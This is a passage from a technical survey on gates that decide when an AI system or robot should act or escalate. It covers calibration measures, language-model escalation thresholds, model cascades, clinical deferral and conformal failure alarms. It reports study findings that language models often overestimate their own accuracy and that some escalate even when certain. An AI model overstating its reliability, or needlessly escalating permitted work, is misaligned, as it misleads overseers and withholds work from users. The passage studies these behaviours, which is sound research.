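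$$\text{extra cost per case} = c_w\,\lvert q-t\rvert \;\le\; c_w\,\lvert q-p\rvert ,$$

because *t* lies between *p* and *q*. The average of |*q* − *p*| over all cases is the ECE, so a gate with the correct threshold loses at most $c_w$ × ECE per case on average.

With $c_w = 4$ and $c_l = 1$, a group with *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.35 adds 0.4 per case to the cost, while a group with *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.20 adds nothing, even though both have a gap of 0.15 and add equally to the ECE. The bound can therefore be very loose. The robot's raw forecasts have an ECE of 0.058, which bounds the extra cost at $0.23 per parcel, but the actual extra cost at the 25% threshold is zero. If an interruption cost $0.60, the threshold would be 15%, and using the raw forecasts would waste $0.06 per parcel.

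A constant bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. If a model always overstates its chance of success by ten percentage points, a gate set to allow failure rates up to 25% actually allows rates up to 35%.

The bound holds only when the threshold matches the costs. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) retracts an earlier claim that the bound holds for any threshold and gives a counterexample. An error costs 1, and escalating to a stronger model costs 0.25 in total, including that model's own mistakes. The weaker model should therefore act only if its chance of success is above 75%, but the gate uses a threshold of 50%. If the true chance is 49% and the estimate is 51%, the gate lets the weaker model act, at an expected cost of 0.51. That is 0.26 more than the cost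 of escalating, although the estimate is off by only 0.02.

The bound also compares the gate only with the best decisions that the same forecasts allow, so the robot's constant forecast of 8.2% shows no loss, although its gate costs $328 instead of $268. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score. The extra cost over the best possible forecast is at most $c_w$ times the square root of the difference between the two Brier scores. If the fitted forecasts are the best possible, the constant forecast loses at most $0.45 per parcel by this limit, and its actual loss is $0.06.

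### Calibration measures built for decisions

The derivation defines ECE with each distinct forecast as its own group. With a continuous score, almost every forecast is unique, and a single outcome gives very little information about the failure rate at that value. Analysts therefore group forecasts into bins, but the bound can then fail. Suppose half the cases have *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.30, and the other half have *p* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.20. In a single bin the errors cancel and the ECE is zero, yet at a threshold of 25% the gate makes the wrong decision for both groups.

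*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes *cutoff calibration error*, which an analyst can estimate from a sample and which still limits the loss from decisions. For each interval of forecasts, the analyst sums the differences between outcomes and forecasts and divides by the total number of cases. The measure is the largest absolute result. For the robot's raw forecasts, the low group has 18 fewer failures than forecast, the middle group 30 fewer and the high group 10 more. The worst interval covers the low and middle groups, so the measure is (18 + 30)/1,000 = 0.048. In the example with the canceling errors it is 0.05, which reveals the problem that the single bin hides.

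With the costs used here, a gate's loss exceeds that of the best alternative cutoff on the same score by at most $2c_w$ times the cutoff calibration error. This guarantee is weaker than the one from ECE because it ignores rules that switch back and forth, such as stopping moderately risky actions but letting the riskiest through. Such a rule would make little sense for a gate, so little is lost by ignoring it. Rossellini and colleagues also prove that isotonic regression keeps the cutoff error small on finite samples, whereas Platt scaling can leave a large error even with unlimited data if the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

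In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee that covers every possible rule. They begin with an earlier measure, *calibration decision loss*, which is the most that any user with stakes between 0 and 1 could have gained, in hindsight, by responding differently to particular forecasts. It cannot be estimated reliably. If perfectly calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the measured loss is at least 1/9 in every sample, however large, because each forecast is unique and the best response to it can be chosen after its outcome is known. They prove that no measure can be estimated reliably if it protects users who act on the exact forecast.

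Their solution is to have the gate round each forecast down before comparing it with the threshold. With *T* calibration cases, the gate rounds to about $T^{1/3}$ levels, or ten levels for 1,000 cases. Twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts is then a valid limit on the loss. Ordinary binned ECE can therefore support a guarantee, provided that the gate uses the same bins as the ECE calculation. Bairaktari and colleagues' own measure uses soft bins and needs fewer cases for the same precision.

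An engineer with one gate and fixed costs may not need any of these measures. They can add up the gate's costs on fresh labelled cases and check whether another threshold would have lowered the total. The general measures are useful when costs change, or when several users with different costs rely on the same probability.

### Thresholds inside language models

A language model that works as an agent often makes this decision itself, with no separate gate. Whenever it sends a message or changes a file, it implicitly decides not to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this decision, using records of human decisions: hotel bookings that guests kept or canceled, loan applications, Wikipedia comments that readers labelled as toxic or harmless, and film ratings. They also used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars as a secondary check.

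In each trial, the model read a scenario and a hint from a simple decision tree, which included the accuracy of the tree's rule. The model made a prediction, then in a second turn saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers plotted the escalation rate against the rule's accuracy, fitted a straight line, and defined the *implicit threshold* as the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation. The last column below gives the ratio $c_w/c_l$ that would justify each threshold.

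| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The prompts in this part of the study gave no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong. But if a company replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, its system would go from treating an error as about twice as bad as an escalation to treating it as eleven times as bad, without anyone deciding on the change. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-nano is more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini.

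The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), this self-estimate was higher than the actual accuracy. The method assumes that a model's self-estimate affects escalation in the same way as a figure in the prompt, so the evidence is less direct than a comparison of stated confidence with results. GPT-5-mini's mean self-estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

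Next, they told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The scores below are the percentage of choices that match the optimal rule, which is to escalate when accuracy is below 75%.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
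| Both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it also reasoned at length. With reasoning alone, Qwen predicted more accurately but also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall.

Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on example answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The fine-tuned model made the optimal choice almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

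This near-perfect result depends on the accuracy figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed that figure, the share of optimal choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. Accuracies in that range are close to a constant forecast, so the model will nearly always act at a ratio of 4 and nearly always escalate at a ratio of 10, whatever the case. Fine-tuning taught the model to apply the threshold, which an external gate can do in one line of code, but not to estimate the failure probability of each case.

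### When the fallback also makes mistakes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the human's preference as the right answer, so in their setup the human can't be wrong. Real reviewers make mistakes, and so do the stronger models that often take their place. If the fallback fails at rate *r* on a case, escalating costs $c_l + c_w r$, and it is worthwhile only when

$$p - r > \frac{c_l}{c_w} .$$

The gate should compare the model's failure probability with the fallback's error rate on the same kind of case, because the fallback's average over all cases can be badly misleading. The robot fails on 40% of the parcels in its high group. If a failure costs $4 and a handoff costs $1, handing these parcels to a worker saves money only if the worker drops fewer than 15% of them. A worker who drops 2% of ordinary parcels might drop 20% of these if they are wet or oddly shaped.

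Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that this rule is optimal for a *cascade*, in which a model that uses little compute answers first and can pass a case to one that uses more. They also show when a gate can ignore *r* and use only the first model's confidence. If the second model's error rate is the same everywhere, *r* only raises the threshold by a constant. More generally, confidence is enough if the cases where the first model is least reliable are also those where the second improves on it most. Confidence is not enough when the second model is good at only some kinds of input, because the gate will also send it inputs that it handles worse than the first model. It is also not enough when some labels are essentially random, because both models are then guessing and running the second uses compute without improving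 accuracy.

Simulations can make cascades look better than they are. Shaikh simulated a cascade of a weak model that is right 60% of the time and a strong one that is right 90% of the time. The cascade was right 96.0% of the time while escalating 40% of queries. Shaikh advises readers to disregard the apparent gain over the strong model, because the simulation makes the strong model equally reliable on easy and hard queries. In practice, queries that are hard for one model are often hard for the other.

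With real models, the gain may be mostly a lower price. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cheap model, JEV, that judges items and passes them to GPT-6 when its confidence is below 0.9. Over 4,850 items, JEV escalated 23%, and the pair scored 90.2%, against 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, a difference that chance could explain. The fee fell from $7.60 to $2.50 per 1,000 judgments. *JEV-as-a-Judge* had no figure for the cost of an error, so it chooses the cheapest threshold that meets an accuracy target on labelled items. This approach is related to the gates with bounded error rates in a later section.

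### Deferring to clinicians

The best-known medical example of a gate with a fallible fallback is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes the system. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model that scores each scan from 0 (no disease) to 1 (disease). It uses past cases for which the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, are all known. From these it estimates how well the model and the clinicians do at each score, and it defers to the clinicians wherever they do better, usually in the middle of the range. A weight sets how much missed disease counts relative to false alarms.

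CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores because many cut-offs can fit a small set of cases equally well. Smoothing made little difference on large data sets, but on a US data set with only 26 cancers available for tuning, it worked better than searching for cut-offs directly.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain two clinicians read each scan, with a third opinion if needed, and this process found 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the healthy women. With CoDoC deferring to the same process, the figures rose to 68.3% and 96.9%, and readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers report a 25% reduction in false positives and a 66% reduction in workload, although the two clearance rates imply that false positives fell by only about a fifth.

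These results come from archived opinions. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research purely theoretical and note that clinicians may interact differently with such a system. The readers in the archive saw the usual mix of scans, most of them easy. A reader who sees only scans with uncertain model scores could become more careful or more tired, and either would change *r*.

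CoDoC's tuberculosis results show that deferral can fail to help when the fallback adds little. The researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, with readings by radiologists and by five commercial AI systems. Deferring some cases to radiologists reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of the systems but did not help the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better gate could help those two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral regions and fitted them directly to the test cases, which gives an unrealistically favorable result. Even then, deferral brought almost no improvement. The radiologists were sometimes right when these systems were wrong, but those cases could not be identified from the score.

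*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later study of liver scans, built on the same idea. It found a clearer division of labor between radiologists, who were better at recognizing cirrhosis, and the model, which was better at early fibrosis. The combined system needed a radiologist's assessment for only 8 to 26% of patients, and it staged the disease about as well as elastography, a scan that measures liver stiffness.

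## Robot arms: success probabilities fitted to labelled runs

A robot arm makes hundreds of small movements before anyone knows whether it has completed its task, so a safety gate has to predict an outcome that may be many steps away.

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", and output motor commands. Developers usually start from a language model that can process images and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, represents each movement as seven numbers: three for the hand's change in position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. For each number, it assigns probabilities to 256 possible values, called *action tokens*, and picks the most probable. It then processes a new image to produce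 the next movement.

These probabilities measure how predictable the next movement is, whereas failure means that the whole task is unfinished when time runs out. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that the two can be unrelated. If the demonstrators opened and closed the gripper at random while the hand was empty, a model that imitates them perfectly will make very uncertain predictions about the gripper, although its position at that moment doesn't matter. It is more dangerous for a gate that the model may predict the next movement with certainty after the robot has knocked over the bottle and can no longer complete the task.

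Confidence in the next movement is therefore only a proxy for success, and sometimes a poor one. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) scored OpenVLA's runs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, by the probability of the model's least certain token. This score separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.45).

### Confidence before the first movement

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the proxy is calibrated anyway. Their score for OpenVLA is the average probability of the seven chosen tokens,

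$$c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} m_d ,$$

where $m_d$ is the probability of the token chosen for number *d*. They treat *c* as the success confidence for the whole task. In most of their experiments they compute it from the first image, before the arm moves, when a gate can still refuse the task safely.

They tested OpenVLA and three other VLAs on four LIBERO suites, each with ten tasks and 50 starting positions per task, or 500 runs. Including compressed versions of OpenVLA, there were 22 combinations of model and suite. The table gives the success rate and ECE for the uncompressed models:

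| Suite | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8%, 0.088 | 86.0%, 0.113 | 97.2%, 0.162 | 89.4%, 0.099 |
| Object | 88.0%, 0.060 | 93.6%, 0.046 | 96.2%, 0.082 | 96.0%, 0.210 |
| Goal | 75.8%, 0.151 | 84.6%, 0.129 | 95.8%, 0.116 | 88.0%, 0.065 |
| LIBERO-10 | 53.2%, 0.381 | 77.2%, 0.175 | 93.2%, 0.134 | 67.4%, 0.184 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct are better calibrated on the suites where they succeed more often. UniVLA and NORA show no clear pattern, and NORA has its worst ECE on the suite where it succeeds most often. UniVLA's calibration error on Spatial must be mostly underconfidence, because the model succeeds 97.2% of the time there and overconfidence can account for at most 2.8 percentage points of the error. A gate using UniVLA's raw score would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

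OpenVLA's pattern may arise simply because its average confidence stayed nearly constant while its success rate varied, so it looked better calibrated on suites where it succeeded more often. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was between 91% and 94% on all four suites, while its success rate ranged from 53% to 88%. Zollo and Zemel checked for this by replacing each run's confidence with the average for its suite. They conclude that the match between average confidence and success rate explains part of the pattern but not all of it. However, the replacement changed the Brier scores little, so the differences in confidence between runs carried little information. In all 22 combinations, the raw score had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast equal to the suite's success rate (0.150 against 0.142 for OpenVLA on Spatial).

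The first of the two proposed corrections averages the VLA's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, written by a language model. For example, "pick up the black bowl" becomes "lift the black bowl". The robot still follows the original instruction. Averaging lowered OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The other three models, tested only on Spatial, barely changed. An ECE of 0.053 is close to the 0.047 that a perfectly calibrated forecast would typically get by chance with 500 runs and 12 bins. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.150 to 0.145 on Spatial, which is still worse than the constant forecast. Part of the gain may come simply from OpenVLA being less confident on the rewordings, since it was fine-tuned on the original wording.

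The second correction is Platt scaling with a separate curve for each of the seven numbers. Nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper, but few rotate the wrist far, so the same token probability can mean different things. ECE differed by up to a factor of two between the numbers. The corrected score is

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d m_d+\beta_d)}} ,$$

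with $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ fitted to the outcomes of a fifth of the runs. In some settings this reduced ECE by almost 20% compared with a single curve for the average. A fifth of the runs is only 100, though, and for OpenVLA on Spatial about 17 of those are failures, which is little data for 14 parameters. Averaging seven calibrated forecasts also doesn't generally produce a calibrated one.

Waiting until partway through a task to estimate the probability of success can also help. For OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites, calibration improved sharply from the start of the task to about the halfway point, then leveled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was also widest near the middle. It closed again towards the end, probably because a robot's confidence in its next movement can be high even after an irreversible mistake.

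Zollo and Zemel sketch a gate that uses this pattern. It stops the robot when the hand is close to an object and confidence is in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one wine-bottle run, confidence fell before the robot touched the bottle, which it later knocked over, so the gate could have prevented the accident. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp, but the robot completed the task. They give only examples and don't report false-alarm or missed-failure rates.

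### Learning which states are familiar

Many newer VLAs have no action tokens. π0.5, for example, uses *flow matching*, which adjusts random numbers in small steps until they form a smooth movement. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its score from the model's internal representation of the scene, the instruction and the robot's posture. Its first stage learns from successful demonstrations how familiar a state is, and its second converts unfamiliarity into a success probability.

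The first stage uses a small network trained on random labels. For each recorded step of each demonstration, the software flips 64 coins and stores the results as +1 or −1. The network then learns to predict these numbers from the representation. If a state occurs only once, the network can memorize its flips, and each squared output is 1. If the same state occurs *n* times, each time with new flips $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. Its expected square is

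$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} c_r\right)^{2}\right] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[c_r^2\right] = \frac{1}{n} ,$$

because the products of different flips average to zero. With four occurrences, for example, the average is 0 with probability 3/8, ±1/2 with probability 1/2 and ±1 with probability 1/8, so the expected square is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. Using 64 coins instead of one makes the result less dependent on luck.

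Real states never repeat exactly, but the network gives similar outputs for similar representations, so the squared output acts as an inverse count of similar states. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. The derivation doesn't cover the states a gate most needs to catch, which are those unlike anything in the demonstrations, where *n* is zero. The score for these states depends on how the network extrapolates.

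The second stage needs outcomes because an unfamiliar state may still be safe. It takes the mean or maximum of the scores so far and fits a Platt curve to labelled successes and failures. The fitted success probability never rises as unfamiliarity grows. For π0.5, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to 50 runs per suite and tested it on the other 450. At a success rate of about 90%, those 50 runs contain only about five failures.

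They compared the method with a constant forecast, a logistic regression on the same kind of representation, and DeepSVDD, which measures distance from successful examples. These are averages over three LIBERO suites, measured halfway through each run:

| Forecast for π0.5 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
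| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.57 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

The constant forecast has the best ECE but, like any constant forecast, cannot rank runs by risk. VLAConf has the best Brier score and AUROC. On OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, it took 65 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 713 for averaging over reworded instructions.

However, a run's halfway point is known only after the run ends. It comes later in failed runs, because they normally continue until the time limit, while successful runs end when the robot finishes. The maximum of a score tends to be higher over more steps, whatever the robot is doing, so some of the AUROC of 0.88 may reflect the length of the runs.

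Forecasts made before the first movement avoid this problem but are much less impressive. VLAConf's average Brier score at that point was 0.161 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.082 for π0.5. A constant forecast equal to each suite's success rate in the same comparison would score about 0.163 and 0.079.

Huang and colleagues also tested handoffs on 300 runs of the Goal suite. When the score triggered a handoff, an expert policy took over for up to four short sequences of movements and then returned control to π0.5.

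| Rule | Runs with help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0% | 88.7% |
| Random | 9% | 89.7% |
| DeepSVDD | 10% | 93.0% |
| VLAConf | 10% | 94.7% |
| VLAConf | 30% | 92.0% |
| Fixed time | 27% | 94.0% |
| Help in every run | 100% | 92.3% |

When the expert helped in 10% of runs, the 30 handoffs produced 18 more successes than no help. But success fell when the expert stepped in more often, and helping in every run was worse than helping in 10%. Some of the difference may be chance, since the 95% interval for the best result runs from 92.3% to 97.0%. A brief handoff may also sometimes spoil a run that would have succeeded. The fallback's own failure rate matters here, as it did with the loan officer and the radiologists.

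Huang and colleagues ranked recordings of complete runs by their highest risk score and chose a cut-off that would give help to 10% of them. Any order-preserving calibration map would have selected the same runs, so the experiment doesn't test the probabilities. A live gate couldn't choose its threshold this way, because the runs would not yet be complete.

On a real Franka arm, they recorded 151 runs of three tasks. The last column is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the task's success rate:

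| Task | Successes | VLAConf ECE | VLAConf Brier | Constant Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast has a better Brier score than the method on all three tasks, although Huang and colleagues write that the confidence signal "remains informative on physical rollouts". The samples are small, and the constant forecast has the unfair advantage of using the final success rate. Still, these results give no evidence that the method can predict which attempts at a task will fail.

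Predictions can also have a low average error and still be badly wrong on a few runs. In one altered version of LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 97% of runs. VLAConf's log-loss there was 0.94, while a constant forecast would have scored about 0.15. Huang and colleagues suggest this happened because VLAConf gave a few failed runs very high confidence of success. A gate would have let such failures through at almost any threshold.

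### Combining scores over a run

A run of 300 movements produces 300 uncertainty scores, but the gate needs a single number at each moment. The simplest choice is the average so far. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Averaging Trap", because a robot can ruin a task in a second or two, and a long average hides such a brief spike in uncertainty.

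Suppose a failing run has a score of 0.5 for 270 steps and 2.0 for the 30 steps in which the robot fumbles a grasp. Its average is 0.65, so a successful run with a steady score of 0.7 looks riskier. Taking the maximum instead ranks these two runs correctly, but a single harmless spike to 3.0 in the successful run would reverse the order. Tang and colleagues found that the plain maximum did worse than the average on simulated robot runs. They instead average the score over short windows and take the highest average. With a 30-step window, the failing run scores 2.0 and the successful one about 0.78, even with the spike.

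They tested this on OpenVLA, using the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many values. The last column adds two refinements: different weights for movements that reverse direction, and separate weights for the seven numbers, of which the gripper's was always among the highest. The figures are AUROCs:

| Suite | Average | Highest 70-step window | With both refinements |
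|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 |

The best windows on LIBERO-10 were 50 to 90 steps long, or about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. Weights tuned on Spatial also beat the average on the other three suites. But Tang and colleagues score whole runs, so failed runs that last until the time limit have more windows and more chances of a high maximum. They also tune the weights for AUROC and choose the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. This gives a stop-or-continue rule but no failure probability, and it ignores how harmful missed failures and false alarms are.

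Francis-Meretzki and colleagues removed the effect of run length by cutting every run of a task to the length of the shortest. On LIBERO-10, the average and maximum of OpenVLA's raw token probabilities then had AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.56. They also trained a small network on the same probabilities over time, using labelled outcomes, so that each prediction matched the next one and the last prediction matched the outcome. It reached an AUROC of 0.73 on tasks outside its training data, so the probabilities do contain information about failure, but simple summaries lose most of it. The network's Brier score was 0.197, compared with 0.364 for the raw average and about 0.25 for a constant forecast. A similar network that used a different VLA's internal features scored 0.215 on real Franka runs, half of which were failures.

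Godwin retrained OpenVLA so that its token confidence would be higher in successful runs than in failed ones. The AUROC of its least certain token, measured at fixed times, rose from 0.45 to 0.73, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A linear probe on the unchanged model reached an AUROC of 0.64, and chance could explain the difference between the probe and the retrained model.

The choice of summary also affects the calibration map. Zollo and Zemel found that averaging all scores so far improved the Brier score but usually worsened ECE, because confidence was lower for failed runs than for successful ones but still far too high. A fitted curve can correct this error. But a running maximum can only rise, so a curve fitted to the maxima of complete runs will understate the failure probability early in a run. The engineer has to fit a separate curve for each stage or include elapsed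 time as an input, and needs enough failures to do so.

### Disagreement between two policies

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use an ensemble to get a score from flow-matching models. They fine-tune the same model twice on the same data in different random orders. Both copies then start from the same random numbers. At each stage *s* of the process, from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished movement), the software compares the adjustments that the two copies would make. The score, *velocity-field disagreement*, approximates

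$$\int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_1(x_s)-v_2(x_s)\rVert^2 \, ds ,$$

where $x_s$ is the unfinished movement and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two adjustments. Römer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' distributions of movements, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is high when the training data don't settle what the robot should do. If the data clearly allow two good movements, both copies should learn both, and the score stays low.

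They assess what they call calibration by ranking ten LIBERO tasks by average score and by success rate, then correlating the two rankings. With its sign reversed so that 1 is best, the correlation was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three different policies, higher than for any other method they tried. But it measures only how well average scores rank tasks. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly with success rates of 99%, 98% and 97%, and also with rates of 90%, 50% and 10%. An engineer would still have to fit a map to labelled runs, as Huang and colleagues did, to learn the failure probability for a score of 2.

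For failure detection, Römer and colleagues set the threshold from successful runs alone (covered in the next section). Balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) averaged 72% over two simulated benchmarks and a real arm, eight points above the best alternative. It was 73% on the real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. The second model added 89 milliseconds to each 170-millisecond planning step. Comparing the two models at only one stage of the process, for one sampled movement instead of eight, cut the extra time to 32 milliseconds and the balanced accuracy to 70%. A copy of the first model with random noise in its weights can replace the second model, which saves the extra training. This version added 29 milliseconds and reached 68%.

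The gate raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs. Together with the 72%, this implies that it caught about 63% of failures. In the real-arm tests, 44% of runs failed. If only 5% of a robot's runs failed and the 81% and 63% rates stayed the same, about 15% of alarms would be for runs that were going to fail.

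## Robot failure alarms calibrated on successful runs

Engineers need recorded failures to fit a failure probability, and on a real robot these are scarce and expensive. A failure can damage the arm or whatever is near it, and old failures may not resemble the next one. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated task in which the same policy, trying to put a square nut on a peg, dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted in different directions or failed to pick it up. Successful runs are easier to collect and are enough to set an alarm with a known limit on false alarms.

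### Ranking the successful runs

Suppose engineers have recorded *n* successful runs and kept one number from each, the highest uncertainty score it reached. They want a threshold that a new successful run will exceed with probability at most *a*. They can get one from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that bound error rates by ranking past cases. (It often produces sets of possible answers, as in the next section, but here it produces a threshold.) The engineers sort the *n* numbers from lowest to highest and take the one at position

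$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The gate raises an alarm when a new run's score goes above this number.

To see why this works, add the new run to the list. If all *n* + 1 runs are exchangeable (every order is equally likely), the new run has the same chance of landing in each of the *n* + 1 positions. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands above position *k*, so without ties

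$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le a .$$

Tied scores can only make false alarms rarer. The method is called *split* conformal prediction because engineers split their data, using some runs to train the score and ranking others.

With *n* = 19 and *a* = 0.05, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19. With only 18 runs, *k* is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. This exceeds the number of scores, so the only valid threshold is infinity and the gate never raises an alarm. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs.

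Leaving out the "+1" matters when there are few runs. The plain 90th percentile of ten runs is roughly the second-highest score, which a new run exceeds with probability 2/11, or 18%, instead of the intended 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that tracks the objects in a scene, uses an uncorrected percentile, so it describes its error level as approximate.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Any one set of 19 runs may happen to have low scores. If the runs are independent, the chance that its threshold gives a false alarm rate above 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%.

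The method keeps one number per run because successive steps of a run are not exchangeable. Whole runs must be exchangeable, and they stop being so if the robot or its surroundings change after calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds from the maximum score in each normal run and lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behavior as reasons the guarantee may not strictly hold in use.

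### What an alarm means

The guarantee covers only successful runs. A gate that ignores the score and stops a random 5% of runs also satisfies it, while missing 95% of failures. Calibrating on more successful runs doesn't fix this, because they contain no information about how high failing runs will score.

The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that a run with an alarm will fail. That depends on the *detection rate* *d*, which is one minus the missed-failure rate, and on the *base rate* *f*, the share of all runs that fail:

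$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{f d}{f d + (1-f)\,a} .$$

Suppose the false alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 60%. In 1,000 runs, the gate would then produce these results on average:

| | 10% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on failing runs | 60 | 6 |
| Alarms on successful runs | 45 | 49.5 |
| Failure probability after an alarm | 57% | 11% |
| Failure probability without an alarm | 4.5% | 0.4% |

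At the warehouse robot's threshold of 25%, the alarm justifies an interruption in the first column but not in the second. The break-even point is a base rate of 2.7%. When developers improve a robot so that it fails less often, a larger share of its alarms are false, even if the score and threshold work as before.

The usual wording makes this easy to misread. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) write in *SAFE* that when a score crosses their threshold, they can "declare a failure with nominal confidence" of 1 − *a*. If *a* = 5%, the nominal confidence is 95%, which is the share of successful runs that finish without an alarm. An engineer who wants the failure probability still needs some recorded failures to estimate *d* and *f*.

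### Thresholds that vary over the run

A constant threshold can miss failures because scores rise and fall during normal runs. If they usually peak while the gripper closes, the threshold has to be above that peak, and the gate won't flag a score that is normal for a grasp but alarming while the arm is still approaching. Setting a separate threshold at the 95th percentile for each step causes too many false alarms. With 20 steps and independent scores, about 64% of successful runs would exceed at least one threshold.

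FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu and colleagues built at the Toyota Research Institute, uses a *conformal band* instead. The engineers divide the successful runs into two groups. From the first they calculate the mean score $\mu_t$ at each step *t* and a scale $s_t$, which can be larger where successful runs vary more. For each run *j* in the second group, with scores $u_{j,t}$, they find the largest scaled deviation above the mean,

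$$D_j = \max_t \frac{u_{j,t}-\mu_t}{s_t} .$$

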